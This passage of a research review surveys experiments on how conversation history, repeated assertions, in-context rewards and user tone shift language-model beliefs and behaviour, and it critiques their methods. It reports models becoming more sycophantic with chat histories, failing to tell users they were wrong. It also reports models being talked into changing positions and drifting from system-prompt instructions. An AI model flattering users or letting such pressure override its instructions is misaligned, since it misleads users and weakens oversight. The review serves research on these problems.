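| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

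The persuasion column matches the results for one technique out of five, in which the persuader relied on facts.

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debate and 13.5% after reading, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the activity because the questions also differed. For debate, Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which the two models had taken opposite sides, and answers to these may change more easily. Debate is also a poor test of the effect of accumulated context alone, because the opposing model argued against GPT-5's answer. Reading is a better test, since the prompt asked only for a summary.

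Geng and colleagues do not report how often a model changes its answer when it is simply asked twice. A model that picks position A with probability p will give different answers on two independent tries with probability 2p(1 − p). If a model were evenly split on 14 of the 51 political questions and certain about the rest, asking everything twice would change about seven answers, or 14%, which is roughly the share GPT-5 changed after reading. Geng and colleagues tested whether the share of changed answers was above zero, but any random variation would push it above zero because the share can't be negative.

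The research runs give a rough idea of how large this problem is. On the same political questions, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, compared with 13.5% after reading, so random variation probably explains little of the change after reading. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 12.2% after research and 10.1% after reading, so we can confidently attribute much less of its change to reading. The behavior results seem even harder to attribute to reading, because the reading and research figures are within five percentage points of each other for every model. Both activities may change behavior about equally, or most of the changes may be noise in the decisions or in the second model's judgments.

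Some of the effects are clearly real, though. Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. After Grok 4 read *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy plan, its ratings moved an average of 56.3 points away from its original positions. After each of seven progressive works, they moved an average of about 1 point or less. Grok 4 may have had less room to move in the progressive direction, but chance alone would hardly produce such a lopsided result.

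When another model used facts or empathy to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. With conservative texts, the share of changed beliefs generally rose as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). But longer conversations and texts also contain more arguments, so separating the effect of length from that of the arguments would require a control with ten rounds, or 80,000 tokens, on an unrelated topic.

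Geng and colleagues tested which part of the text mattered by hiding the sentences most closely related to each political question. The changes in answers mostly persisted, and they conclude that broad framing matters more than specific information. In the reverse test, the model read only the related sentences. For Grok 4, the 50 most relevant sentences from each conservative work changed 90% of answers, the same share as the full text. A small amount of relevant text therefore seems to have been enough for this model, even if it wasn't necessary.

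### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, each holding one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages, and the average history was 34,416 tokens long.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's history, with a short profile distilled from that history, or with unrelated chats joined to match the history's length. The unrelated chats contained factual questions and writing tasks, but no information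 about the student.

With no history, the rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. A real history raised the rate by 12 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and unrelated chats raised it by 9. For GPT-4.1 Mini the increases were 4 and 5 points, and for Llama 4 Scout they were 25 and 15. Neither a real history nor a profile made a significant difference for GPT-5.1.

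In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The comparison only partly supports this. In the unrelated chats, an assistant repeatedly does what the user asks, so their content as well as their length could encourage agreement, just as a dozen bare replies could encourage another. The unrelated chats matched the lengths of the real histories, which ran from about 4,400 to 116,000 tokens, but the regression has no term for length, so it can't show whether longer chats led to more agreement. The Llama 4 Scout figures also leave out 55% of the unrelated chats and 38% of the real histories, because the model produced gibberish after them.

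The profiles had the largest effects, adding 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. But Jain and colleagues supplied each profile in a prompt with an instruction to personalize answers. They suspect that this instruction, although it doesn't mention agreement, mattered more than the information about the user. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile, or with no profile, would help to show whether they are right.

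Political mirroring depended more clearly on content. Two models explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated on a four-point scale how well each explanation reflected their views. The history made no significant difference on average. But mirroring was higher when the model could guess the student's politics more accurately, by 0.20 points per step on a five-step accuracy scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that added or removed the revealing messages, because students who reveal their politics in a chat may differ from others in ways that affect the ratings.

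### Repeating one assertion

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, isolated repetition by asking a question and then asserting the same answer up to 1,000 times, all within a single prompt. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some only after many copies, and some never.

The reason is that an attention layer takes a weighted average of what it reads. Suppose each copy of the assertion adds about a to the weighted sum and b to the total weight, while the text that appears only once adds q and r. After N copies, the output is about

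(q + N·a) / (r + N·b)

which approaches a/b as N grows. Hu and colleagues prove a more general result for a whole network, under assumptions that include an unlimited context window. The difference between the model's scores for the asserted answer and for its original answer settles at a fixed value. If that value favors the asserted answer, enough repetition will flip the answer. Otherwise no amount will.

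An estimate based on this theory correctly identified whether the answer flipped in about 80–86% of cases, averaged across models. The estimate used internal measurements from runs with the same number of copies, so it supports the explanation more than it shows that flips can be forecast. The infinite limit is also unlike any real chat, because text that appears only once, including the question, eventually gets almost no weight in the average.

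Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to measure an instruction's influence by how many times it is repeated. If a user of the coding assistant says "just give me the code" five times, the fifth time may add almost nothing to the first. Or it may add a lot, because the user now sounds impatient and the model has replied in between, neither of which is true of identical copies in one prompt.

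### How long an instruction lasts

Behavior can revert without anyone asking for it if an instruction becomes less effective as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (2026) measures how well models follow rules for their replies over conversations of up to 50 turns. With a single rule from the start, accuracy fell by up to 12% by the end. When the user added further rules every five or ten turns, accuracy dropped noticeably at each addition. Some of this drop may come simply from having more rules to satisfy. If a reply has to satisfy every rule to count, a model that follows each of five rules 95% of the time will succeed only 77% of the time. Even so, models did worse when the user gave the rules one at a time than when the user gave them all together.

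*IHEval* (2025) allows a direct comparison between the effects of an extra turn and a new instruction. The test puts a formatting rule in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. Adding one earlier turn between the rule and the user's current message lowered the average score from 83.5 to 79.6. A conflicting instruction in the current message lowered it from 59.5 to 17.7. The second drop is unsurprising because developers usually train models to follow the user's latest instruction, but it shows how easily a study could mistake obedience to a later instruction for a weakening of an earlier one's effect.

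*Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift from an original instruction levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it. But later turns in the experiment contain mildly conflicting instructions, so some of the apparent drift is presumably the model following the most recent instruction. The leveling off may also partly reflect a compromise between the two instructions.

Repeating an instruction can help show whether a model stops following it because it is far back in the context. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models play assigned personas in simulated conversations and gradually fall out of character. Repeating the persona description or prompting the model to reflect on it slowed the later decline by only 22–38%, which suggests that distance from the description wasn't the only cause. Instructions about specific behaviors, given whenever the model had drifted past a threshold,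 slowed the decline by 87%. But these instructions were new directives that could work whatever caused the drift, so their success doesn't necessarily show why the models drifted.

The influence of content that isn't an instruction can fade too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares two kinds of conversation of the same length. In one, a user gradually reveals more personal things and then returns to small talk; the other is small talk throughout. The difference in the models' behavior shrank over the four turns after the disclosures ended, although the personal messages were still in the context. So a message's presence in the context is a poor guide to how much it still affects the model. The paper notes that the remaining difference may come from the recent conversation in general rather than from the disclosures.

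### Instructions that go against an established pattern

Suppose the coding assistant has given a dozen replies without explanations, and the user then asks it to explain every command from now on. The new instruction conflicts with the accumulated context, so the assistant's next replies show which has the stronger effect.

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) builds tests of this type. In one, thousands of lines of data in a fixed format precede a request for a table. In another, a long passage in Shakespearean style precedes a request for modern slang. In a third, the model must write 500-word essays before it is asked for a one-word summary. If it answers that last request with a paragraph, something earlier in the context is still affecting it. The cause could be either the essays or the requirement to write them, because the context contains both. Keeping the essays and deleting the requirement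 would separate the effect of the old pattern from that of the old directive.

Wan and colleagues showed that a pattern can persist without an instruction behind it. They started maze agents with either a good example or one that wasted steps by going right, left, right, left. Agents that saw the bad example explored badly, and keeping only the recent history did not reliably fix this. The agents had probably already copied the loop into their recent moves, so copies remained after the original example was deleted. For the same reason, an experimenter could delete the first few bare replies from the coding conversation and see no change.

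*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) finds that a model's final answer resembles its previous reply about equally whether the earlier conversation went well or badly. The paper interprets this as indiscriminate copying, which is plausible, but a model that misunderstands a problem may also make the same mistake twice without copying. Changing the earlier reply can distinguish these explanations, which measuring similarity alone can't do.

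### Whether length itself does harm

An ideal test of length alone would add text with no relevant content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attempts this by masking the added text, so that it takes up positions in the context but the model can't attend to it. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens, and the paper concludes that length hurts performance even without distraction.

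*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this. In a task that required finding information in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96–99% when the filler was visible and 48–54% when it was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the words the model can see. The model never encounters such gaps in training, so they may cause the drop in accuracy. Visible filler can also lower accuracy, though. On a general knowledge test, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% with nothing added, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with a similar amount of blank space.

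This also affects conversation experiments that replace earlier replies with placeholders. Li and colleagues, for instance, repeated a neutral phrase until it matched the word count of each reply it replaced. That controls for length, but a model might react to the strangeness of the repetition. Ordinary conversation on an unrelated topic is probably a fairer control, although the advice experiment shows that even this can make some models more agreeable.

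Task type alone doesn't explain the conflicting results, because the two turn-matched studies disagree on problems from the same math benchmark. They used different models, different numbers of problems, and different comparisons. Tack and colleagues compared four turns with seven, while *When Users Change Their Minds* compared a long conversation with a single question. A model that commits too early could lose most of its accuracy in the first few turns and little after that. This doesn't seem to be what happened to GPT-5.1, which lost only a point when the user revealed details over three turns, but it may well be true of Qwen3.5-122B.

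The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In the control with repeated messages, GPT-5.1 got 174 of 200 problems right with four turns and 175 with seven. If ten right answers had become wrong and eleven wrong answers had become right, more than 10% of the answers would have flipped, about the same share as the stated beliefs that GPT-5 changed after reading. Geng and colleagues would have counted those flips as change, but an accuracy score hides them. A math problem also has one correct answer that keeps the model's responses stable, while a question about gun control doesn't.

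Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and check whether a model's choice stays consistent as the context grows. Since no option is wrong, a change can't simply mean that the model got better or worse at the task. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics improved consistency.

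Differences in content still best explain the largest effects, because those effects appear within single studies that used one measure throughout. Switching tasks lowered GPT-5.1's performance far more than revealing details over the same three turns, and Grok 4 moved much further after conservative books than after progressive ones. Length can matter too, since unrelated chats affected Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. But a researcher who finds that a model changed after 40 turns should first check what those turns contained.

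## Experiments with rewards written into the conversation

The simplest feedback those turns can contain is a numerical score. In these experiments, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and tries again with the earlier attempt and its score in the context. Models often improve over repeated rounds. Some researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. They claim that the model treats the score as a reward, repeating what scored well and avoiding what scored badly, although its weights stay fixed. The rival explanation is that the model copies the earlier attempts as examples and the scores hardly matter. A score alone indicates how good a reply was but not what to change, so these experiments test something close to pure implicit feedback.

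### How a reward differs from an example

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, analyze a reward-driven update that makes the difference precise. An agent chooses repeatedly among a few options and receives a reward r each time. In the simplest version of the update, the preference for an option after t rounds is

preference = (c/t) × Σ (r − λ)

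where c and λ are constants and the sum covers the rounds in which the agent chose that option. A reward above λ makes the option more likely next time, and a reward below λ makes it less likely. For an agent that only copies, each earlier choice would add the same positive amount whatever the reward. Swapping the high and low rewards would therefore reverse the first agent's preferences and leave the second agent's unchanged.

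Yu and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer attention network, trained on enough records of this algorithm, will imitate it in context, even with reward functions it hasn't seen. But developers train chat models on very different text, and the proof doesn't show that those models learn from rewards in the same way.

### The case for in-context reinforcement learning

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) support their argument in *Reward Is Enough* with a simple loop. The prompt contains the task and as many of the model's earlier attempts as fit, each followed by a number labeled "Reward". It also contains an instruction that alternates from round to round between trying something completely different from every earlier attempt and using those attempts to earn a higher reward. In another version, the model chooses between the two.

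One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The same model, GPT-4.1, provided the rewards by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. Another task, ScienceWorld, is a text simulation of school science experiments that supplies its own rewards. Song and colleagues compared the loop with three other methods. Best-of-N makes many separate attempts and keeps the best, Self-Refine has the model criticize its own work, and Reflexion has it write a reflection on what went wrong. The table shows the best result each method had reached by the last round, averaged over problems.

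| Method | Game of 24 (solved) | ScienceWorld (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in context, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

In a creative writing task, an automated judge preferred the loop's output to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Best-of-N's 94% of the time.

These are large gains, but the methods differ in more than the reward. For example, Best-of-N never shows the model its earlier attempts, and 50 deliberately varied guesses at a number puzzle will cover more possibilities than 50 similar ones. Song and colleagues tested whether variety explained the gains by asking for a different answer every time and leaving out the rewards. Performance was clearly worse, but this version also left out the instruction to build on the best attempts, so the missing rewards may not explain the whole drop. Performance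 also fell when they set every reward to zero, though that isn't quite the same as giving no reward, because a row of zeros suggests that every attempt failed.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini tried to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the attempt. After 200 rounds the loop reached 0.59, while the other three methods reached 0.44 to 0.46. The model can't have memorized these abstracts, so this is better evidence that the rewards helped. But ROUGE-recall doesn't penalize length, and a longer abstract will usually match more words. The model may have learned from the rewards to write more, or its attempts may have grown longer for some other reason.

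Some internal evidence also suggests that rewards affect how models process earlier attempts. Song and colleagues randomly labeled earlier attempts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention a model, Qwen3-32B, gave to each one. Attention correlated significantly with the reward in 597 of the model's 2,048 attention heads (the units that draw information from the context), when chance would produce about 102. Because the labels were random, the quality of the attempts can't explain this. But the result doesn't show that the model uses the rewards to do better, because Song and colleagues never measured task performance with random or flipped rewards.

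### Changing the rewards but keeping the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, made that comparison. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the Python problems, the reward was the share of automated tests that the program passed. The context showed earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards or flipped rewards. Flipping replaces a reward r with

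r_max − r + r_min

so a program that passed 90% of its tests appears with a score of 10%.

The model did better with earlier attempts and their true rewards in the context than with no earlier attempts. Flipping the rewards removed only a little of this gain, and randomizing or omitting them made no significant difference on any benchmark. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit from rewards. On HumanEval+, true rewards beat missing rewards by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.

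The four versions also built up different attempts, so Kwon and colleagues ran a second test with fixed attempts. They took five attempts at each problem, showed the same five in every version, and changed only the rewards. Six models each tried 30 problems from each Python benchmark, giving 360 task-model pairs. They counted a pair as reward-sensitive if true rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and having no earlier attempts.

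Only 14 of the 360 pairs (3.9%) met this standard. Another 133 improved with true rewards but did at least as well with random or flipped ones, and 213 didn't improve. The 14 are therefore better compared with the 147 pairs that improved, of which they make up about 10%.

Even the 3.9% figure is hard to interpret. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would beat both random and flipped rewards at least a third of the time by chance. The observed share is much lower, probably because many scores tied (a model may solve an easy problem every time) and the rule counts a tie as insensitive. So the test provides little evidence that rewards help, but 3.9% isn't a good estimate of how often they do.

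### How much seeing an attempt raises its probability

Kwon and colleagues then measured how strongly each attempt in the context influenced the model. They showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a problem and calculated how probable it would be to write one of them again. Then they removed that attempt and repeated the calculation. Write τ for the attempt, q for the problem, m for the instructions and M for the set of ten. The leave-one-out difference is

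ΔLOO = log P(τ | q, m, M) − log P(τ | q, m, M without τ)

averaged over the tokens in the attempt. Suppose the model gives each token of a failed program a probability of 45% when that program isn't in the context, and 68% when it is. The natural logarithms are about −0.80 and −0.39, and the difference is about 0.41. This is close to the 0.416 that Kwon and colleagues found for the worst of the ten attempts when they showed no rewards. Seeing a failed attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely, on average.

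They also drew 500 samples in each condition and counted how often the model reproduced an attempt, ignoring superficial differences in the code.

| Context | Worst attempt: ΔLOO | Worst attempt: copied | Best attempt: ΔLOO | Best attempt: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
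| This attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

All the changes in ΔLOO are in the direction reinforcement learning predicts. A true low reward made the worst attempt less likely, and a false high reward made it more likely. But neither changed ΔLOO by more than 0.058 (about 14% of 0.416) compared with showing no reward. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the attempts and the reward has a small influence.

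The 14% figure depends on which conditions are compared. Changing the worst attempt's reward from true to flipped moves ΔLOO by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416, and this is arguably the fairer measure because it compares a bad score with a good one. The choice of attempt also matters. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised copying of it by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised copying by another 1.2, so the reward had the larger effect. However, these differences are small and copying was rare. If the 500 samples are the total across all problems, 1.2 points is barely more than one standard error.

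### What changes the rate of copying

Kwon and colleagues also counted how often a new program matched any of the ten earlier attempts. Some matches are inevitable because a short problem has only a few natural solutions.

| Context | Programs matching any earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Every attempt marked as a failure | about 27% |
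| True rewards, with an instruction not to imitate repeated failures | about 30% |
| True rewards, with the best attempt moved to the end | 41.9% |
| Attempts with a written reflection on them | about 18% |
| The reflection alone | about 12% |

Neither marking everything as a failure nor the instruction, which also asked for "a meaningfully different direction from the shown history", reduced copying much. The accumulated context outweighed an explicit directive, at least in a 9-billion-parameter model.

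More specific guidance seems to have worked better. In the written reflection, the model summarized what was going wrong and what a better attempt should change. When this text appeared beside the attempts, copying fell almost to the level seen with no attempts in the context. Kwon and colleagues report this as a side result and don't isolate the cause, but it suggests that the model could depart from its earlier work when the context described an alternative. Telling the coding assistant to "stop doing that" might likewise have less effect than telling it what to do instead.

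Position mattered more than reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%, while moving it to the beginning raised the rate to 5.5%. The paper's appendix gives 14.9% for the end-of-list condition, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of about one percentage point.

But moving the worst attempt to last place had almost no effect, and the model copied it only 3.2% of the time. Similarly, five extra copies of the best attempt raised its rate to 22.8%, while five extra copies of the worst raised its rate only to 3.5%. A model that copied whatever was recent or frequent would presumably have copied the worst attempt more as well. The model may have used the rewards to decide what to copy, or it may have been more likely to write the better code anyway. Flipping the reward of the attempt in last place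 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether the content of the attempts matters

Kwon and colleagues argue that the model relies on what the attempts look like more than on whether they make sense. On MBPP+, the average reward was 0.245 with intact attempts and 0.243 with their middle lines shuffled. Splicing two attempts together line by line gave 0.251, although most of the resulting programs wouldn't run. Using attempts at a different problem lowered the reward to 0.122.

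This shows that the attempts don't have to work to be useful, but shuffled code is still informative because it contains the right formulas and function names. Kwon and colleagues also found that showing the model its highest-scoring attempts gave better results than showing it the lowest-scoring ones, so quality does matter. It is less clear that the attempts need to be relevant to the task. In ScienceWorld, the average score was −42.2 with the model's own accumulated attempts and −43.0 with attempts at another task.

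### Random and flipped labels

Kwon and colleagues see their result as a new case of an older finding about in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task, such as movie reviews labeled positive or negative, and then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and 12 combinations of model and method, performance generally fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance more, as did using random English words as labels in models that predicted the label directly. The models seemed to learn the kind of text and the kind of answers from the examples, rather than which answer went with which text.

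Flipped labels test whether a model can learn from labels better than random labels do, because random labels contain no consistent pattern to learn. If every positive review is labeled "negative", a model that learns the pairing should score well below chance when judged against the true labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that large models did this and small ones mostly didn't. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made models less likely to reverse a label's ordinary meaning.

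Later work has made the division between large and small models less sharp. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually do significant harm in the models tested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), eight flipped examples lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 52.8%, compared with 79.3% for correct examples. The flipped labels clearly affected the model's answers, but on most tasks they made them less accurate without reversing them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters could learn some flipped labels.

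Model size still seems to matter. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the preference for the flipped label rose steadily with size, from roughly zero at 0.6 billion parameters to a clear preference at 8 billion. *When Context Misleads* (2026) finds a drawback to larger size. Among Qwen3 base models, which have had no training as assistants, larger models were generally worse at resisting misleading examples.

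Even the finding about random labels depends on the labels being mixed. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same wrong label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, because the models treated the labels they had seen as the only possible answers. When the labels were varied nonsense words, the models still answered mostly with those words.

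Labels also looked unimportant until researchers tried larger models and consistent flips. If rewards work like labels, that is a reason not to generalize from Kwon and colleagues' small models. They did use flips, but their open models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, their commercial ones were mid-range systems such as GPT-5-mini, and none was known to have more than 100 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated their test on a leading model.

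### Larger models and simpler choices

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from larger models. Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, retried problems up to 20 times with their earlier answers in the context. On a 2025 math competition, their average best accuracy was 74.1% with no feedback and 84.6% when each answer came with a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the models had only been copying, the verdicts should have made little difference.

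Tu and colleagues also gave every answer the same verdict, either "correct" or "incorrect". This lowered performance by an average of 7.6% on the math competition and 2.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. So large models do respond to feedback, including false feedback. But a verdict on a math answer, like a user's correction, is also information. A model that reads "incorrect" can rule that answer out without any tendency to seek reward.

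*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used a task in which copying is of little use. The model repeatedly chooses among three options with different average rewards and sees the average reward so far for each option it has tried. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found the best one about as efficiently as a standard algorithm. These models were evidently using the rewards, since the options differed in no other way.

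The options' names could override the rewards, though. Austin and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose from about 0.15 to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the scenario. Gemini's stayed between 0.17 and 0.27. Each condition had only ten runs, but an increase as large as Qwen's is unlikely to be noise.

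Together with Kwon and colleagues' results, this suggests that rewards matter most when the model has no strong expectation of its own. The model has seen a lot of code similar to a short Python problem and can often judge an attempt without the score, but it has no expectations about "f4tjo5". Song and colleagues' abstracts may be closer to the second case because a title leaves much of the wording open, which could be why rewards seemed to help there. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed. Song and colleagues told the model to aim for a higher reward, whereas Kwon and colleagues' standard prompt for code described the scores and asked only for a solution.

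Reasoning might also matter. When Kwon and colleagues let Qwen-3.5-9B write a short thought before its code, it copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. They didn't repeat this with flipped rewards, so the model may have been judging the code for itself rather than using the rewards. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, was reward-sensitive in only 2 of 60 cases in the fixed-attempt test.

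### From scores to a user's displeasure

A test score of 0.2 and "ugh, another lecture" both show that a reply fell short, but a model may well respond more strongly to the complaint, because developers train chat models partly on people's reactions. These experiments therefore don't show that a user's annoyance has little effect on a model.

In a version of the ScienceWorld experiment, Kwon and colleagues moved slightly toward ordinary language by replacing the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Flipping these words noticeably lowered performance, although flipping the numbers had not. Austin and colleagues found that numbers have connotations too. Models were much more likely to try another option after a negative reward than after a positive one, even though the ranking of the options was the same in both cases.

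The kind of behavior also matters. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what the user thinks, and the model can often predict the result. But the model can learn whether a particular user wants warnings only from that user, so a reaction to the warnings may be more like the reward for choosing "f4tjo5". In the Gemma experiment, the user's rejections did much to produce frustrated replies. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback in words barely matters, although those rejections carried information too.

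A closer test would apply Kwon and colleagues' method to the coding assistant. The context could hold a dozen recorded replies, half with warnings and half without, each followed by a score from the user. One version would give the high scores to replies without warnings, and the other would give them to replies with warnings. If the next reply is equally likely to contain a warning in both versions, the scores aren't affecting that behavior. Replacing the scores with [praise and annoyance in words](#) would then show whether the user's tone affects the model even when scores don't.

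## Experiments that vary tone and correction

An experimenter can change a score without changing the rest of the context. Changing only a user's tone is harder, because annoyed people also tend to ask for different things. Tone experiments therefore use minimal pairs, in which the task, facts and constraints stay the same and only the tone changes.

### Changing only the manner

The simplest method is to put a polite or rude sentence in front of an unchanged question. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The insult comes before the model has replied, so it isn't a reaction to something the model did, as a complaint like "ugh, another lecture" would be.

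Rewriting the whole message can make the tone sound more natural but may change the task. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, had a language model rewrite 400 tasks to sound frustrated. The rewrites had to keep every number, option and constraint and couldn't add insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. The same model then compared each rewrite with its original and rejected 47. One rejected rewrite referred to the answer options "as given" without listing them. Another added "Are you serious?" to a task that required repeating the request word for word, so it was unclear what to repeat. Three reviewers checked the remaining 353 rewrites and revised five.

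Some instructions get past even these checks. One of the published rewrites includes a request to "actually read this carefully and handle it properly this time", which the neutral version doesn't. Impatient users do say such things, but if a model did better on the version with the request, the cause could be either the frustration or the request for care.

### Tone and accuracy

Cai and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 multiple-choice questions from six subjects. Each question had neutral, very polite and very rude versions, and each model answered every version ten times. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within a subject were statistically significant, when chance would produce two or three. The largest significant differences were in philosophy, where rudeness lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Llama 4 Scout. Most differences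 were also not significant after pooling the subjects into sciences and humanities, though rudeness still lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the humanities by 1.9 points.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, found larger effects in some models. In their earlier test with 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 84.8% after very rude prompts and 80.8% after very polite ones. In the 2026 study, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2% over 50 questions and ten runs, so the advantage of rudeness had almost disappeared. They also tested four models on 570 questions in seven tones, from flattery to death threats, and asked for only the letter of the answer.

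In a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) asked the same four models to reason step by step and measured the length of their replies. For each model, the table shows the accuracy gap between its best and worst tones, and how much shorter its shortest average reply was than its longest.

| Model | Accuracy gap, letter only | Accuracy gap, with reasoning | Length gap, with reasoning |
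|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | 23% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points | 44% |

When the models answered with only a letter, flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.5%, and threats lowered GPT-5-nano's from 82.4% to 71.2%. These effects mostly disappeared in a follow-up where the models wrote out their reasoning. Reasoning may make a model less sensitive to tone, but the follow-up also used different polite and rude sentences, which could also explain the smaller effects.

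The small differences also call for caution. Running the same 570 questions ten times shows how much a score varies between runs, but not whether other questions would give the same result. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better after threats than after neutral prompts, but by 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions.

Tone appears to affect reply length much more than accuracy, but the sentences that set the tone also contained instructions. The rude one included an instruction not to "give any extra text", the polite one included a request to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one included a request for "the single letter". GPT-4o wrote its shortest replies after the rude sentence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote its shortest after the neutral one. The flattering and very polite sentences contained no instructions about length, speed or care, and each model's average reply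 lengths after these two were within 4% of each other. Both sentences are friendly, so this doesn't rule out that annoyance affects length, but it does suggest that instructions caused much of the difference that Kumar and Dobariya attribute to tone.

### Whether the model noticed

If a model answers a frustrated user just as well as a calm one, the frustration may have had no effect, or the model may not have detected it. Luo and colleagues designed their experiment to tell these two possibilities apart. They tested eight models that take speech as input, because a speaker can express frustration in the words, the voice or both. The 353 tasks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions. For each task, a speech synthesizer read a neutral and a frustrated wording, each in a neutral and a frustrated voice, which gave 1,412 clips. The speaker was the same in all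 four clips of a task.

Luo and colleagues follow the psychologist Egon Brunswik in separating three steps: expressing a signal, perceiving it and using it. To check expression, they ran emotion-recognition software on the clips and played excerpts to ten people. To measure perception, they played each clip to the model in a separate request, told it to ignore the words, and asked whether the voice was neutral or frustrated. They measured use by the change in accuracy on the task.

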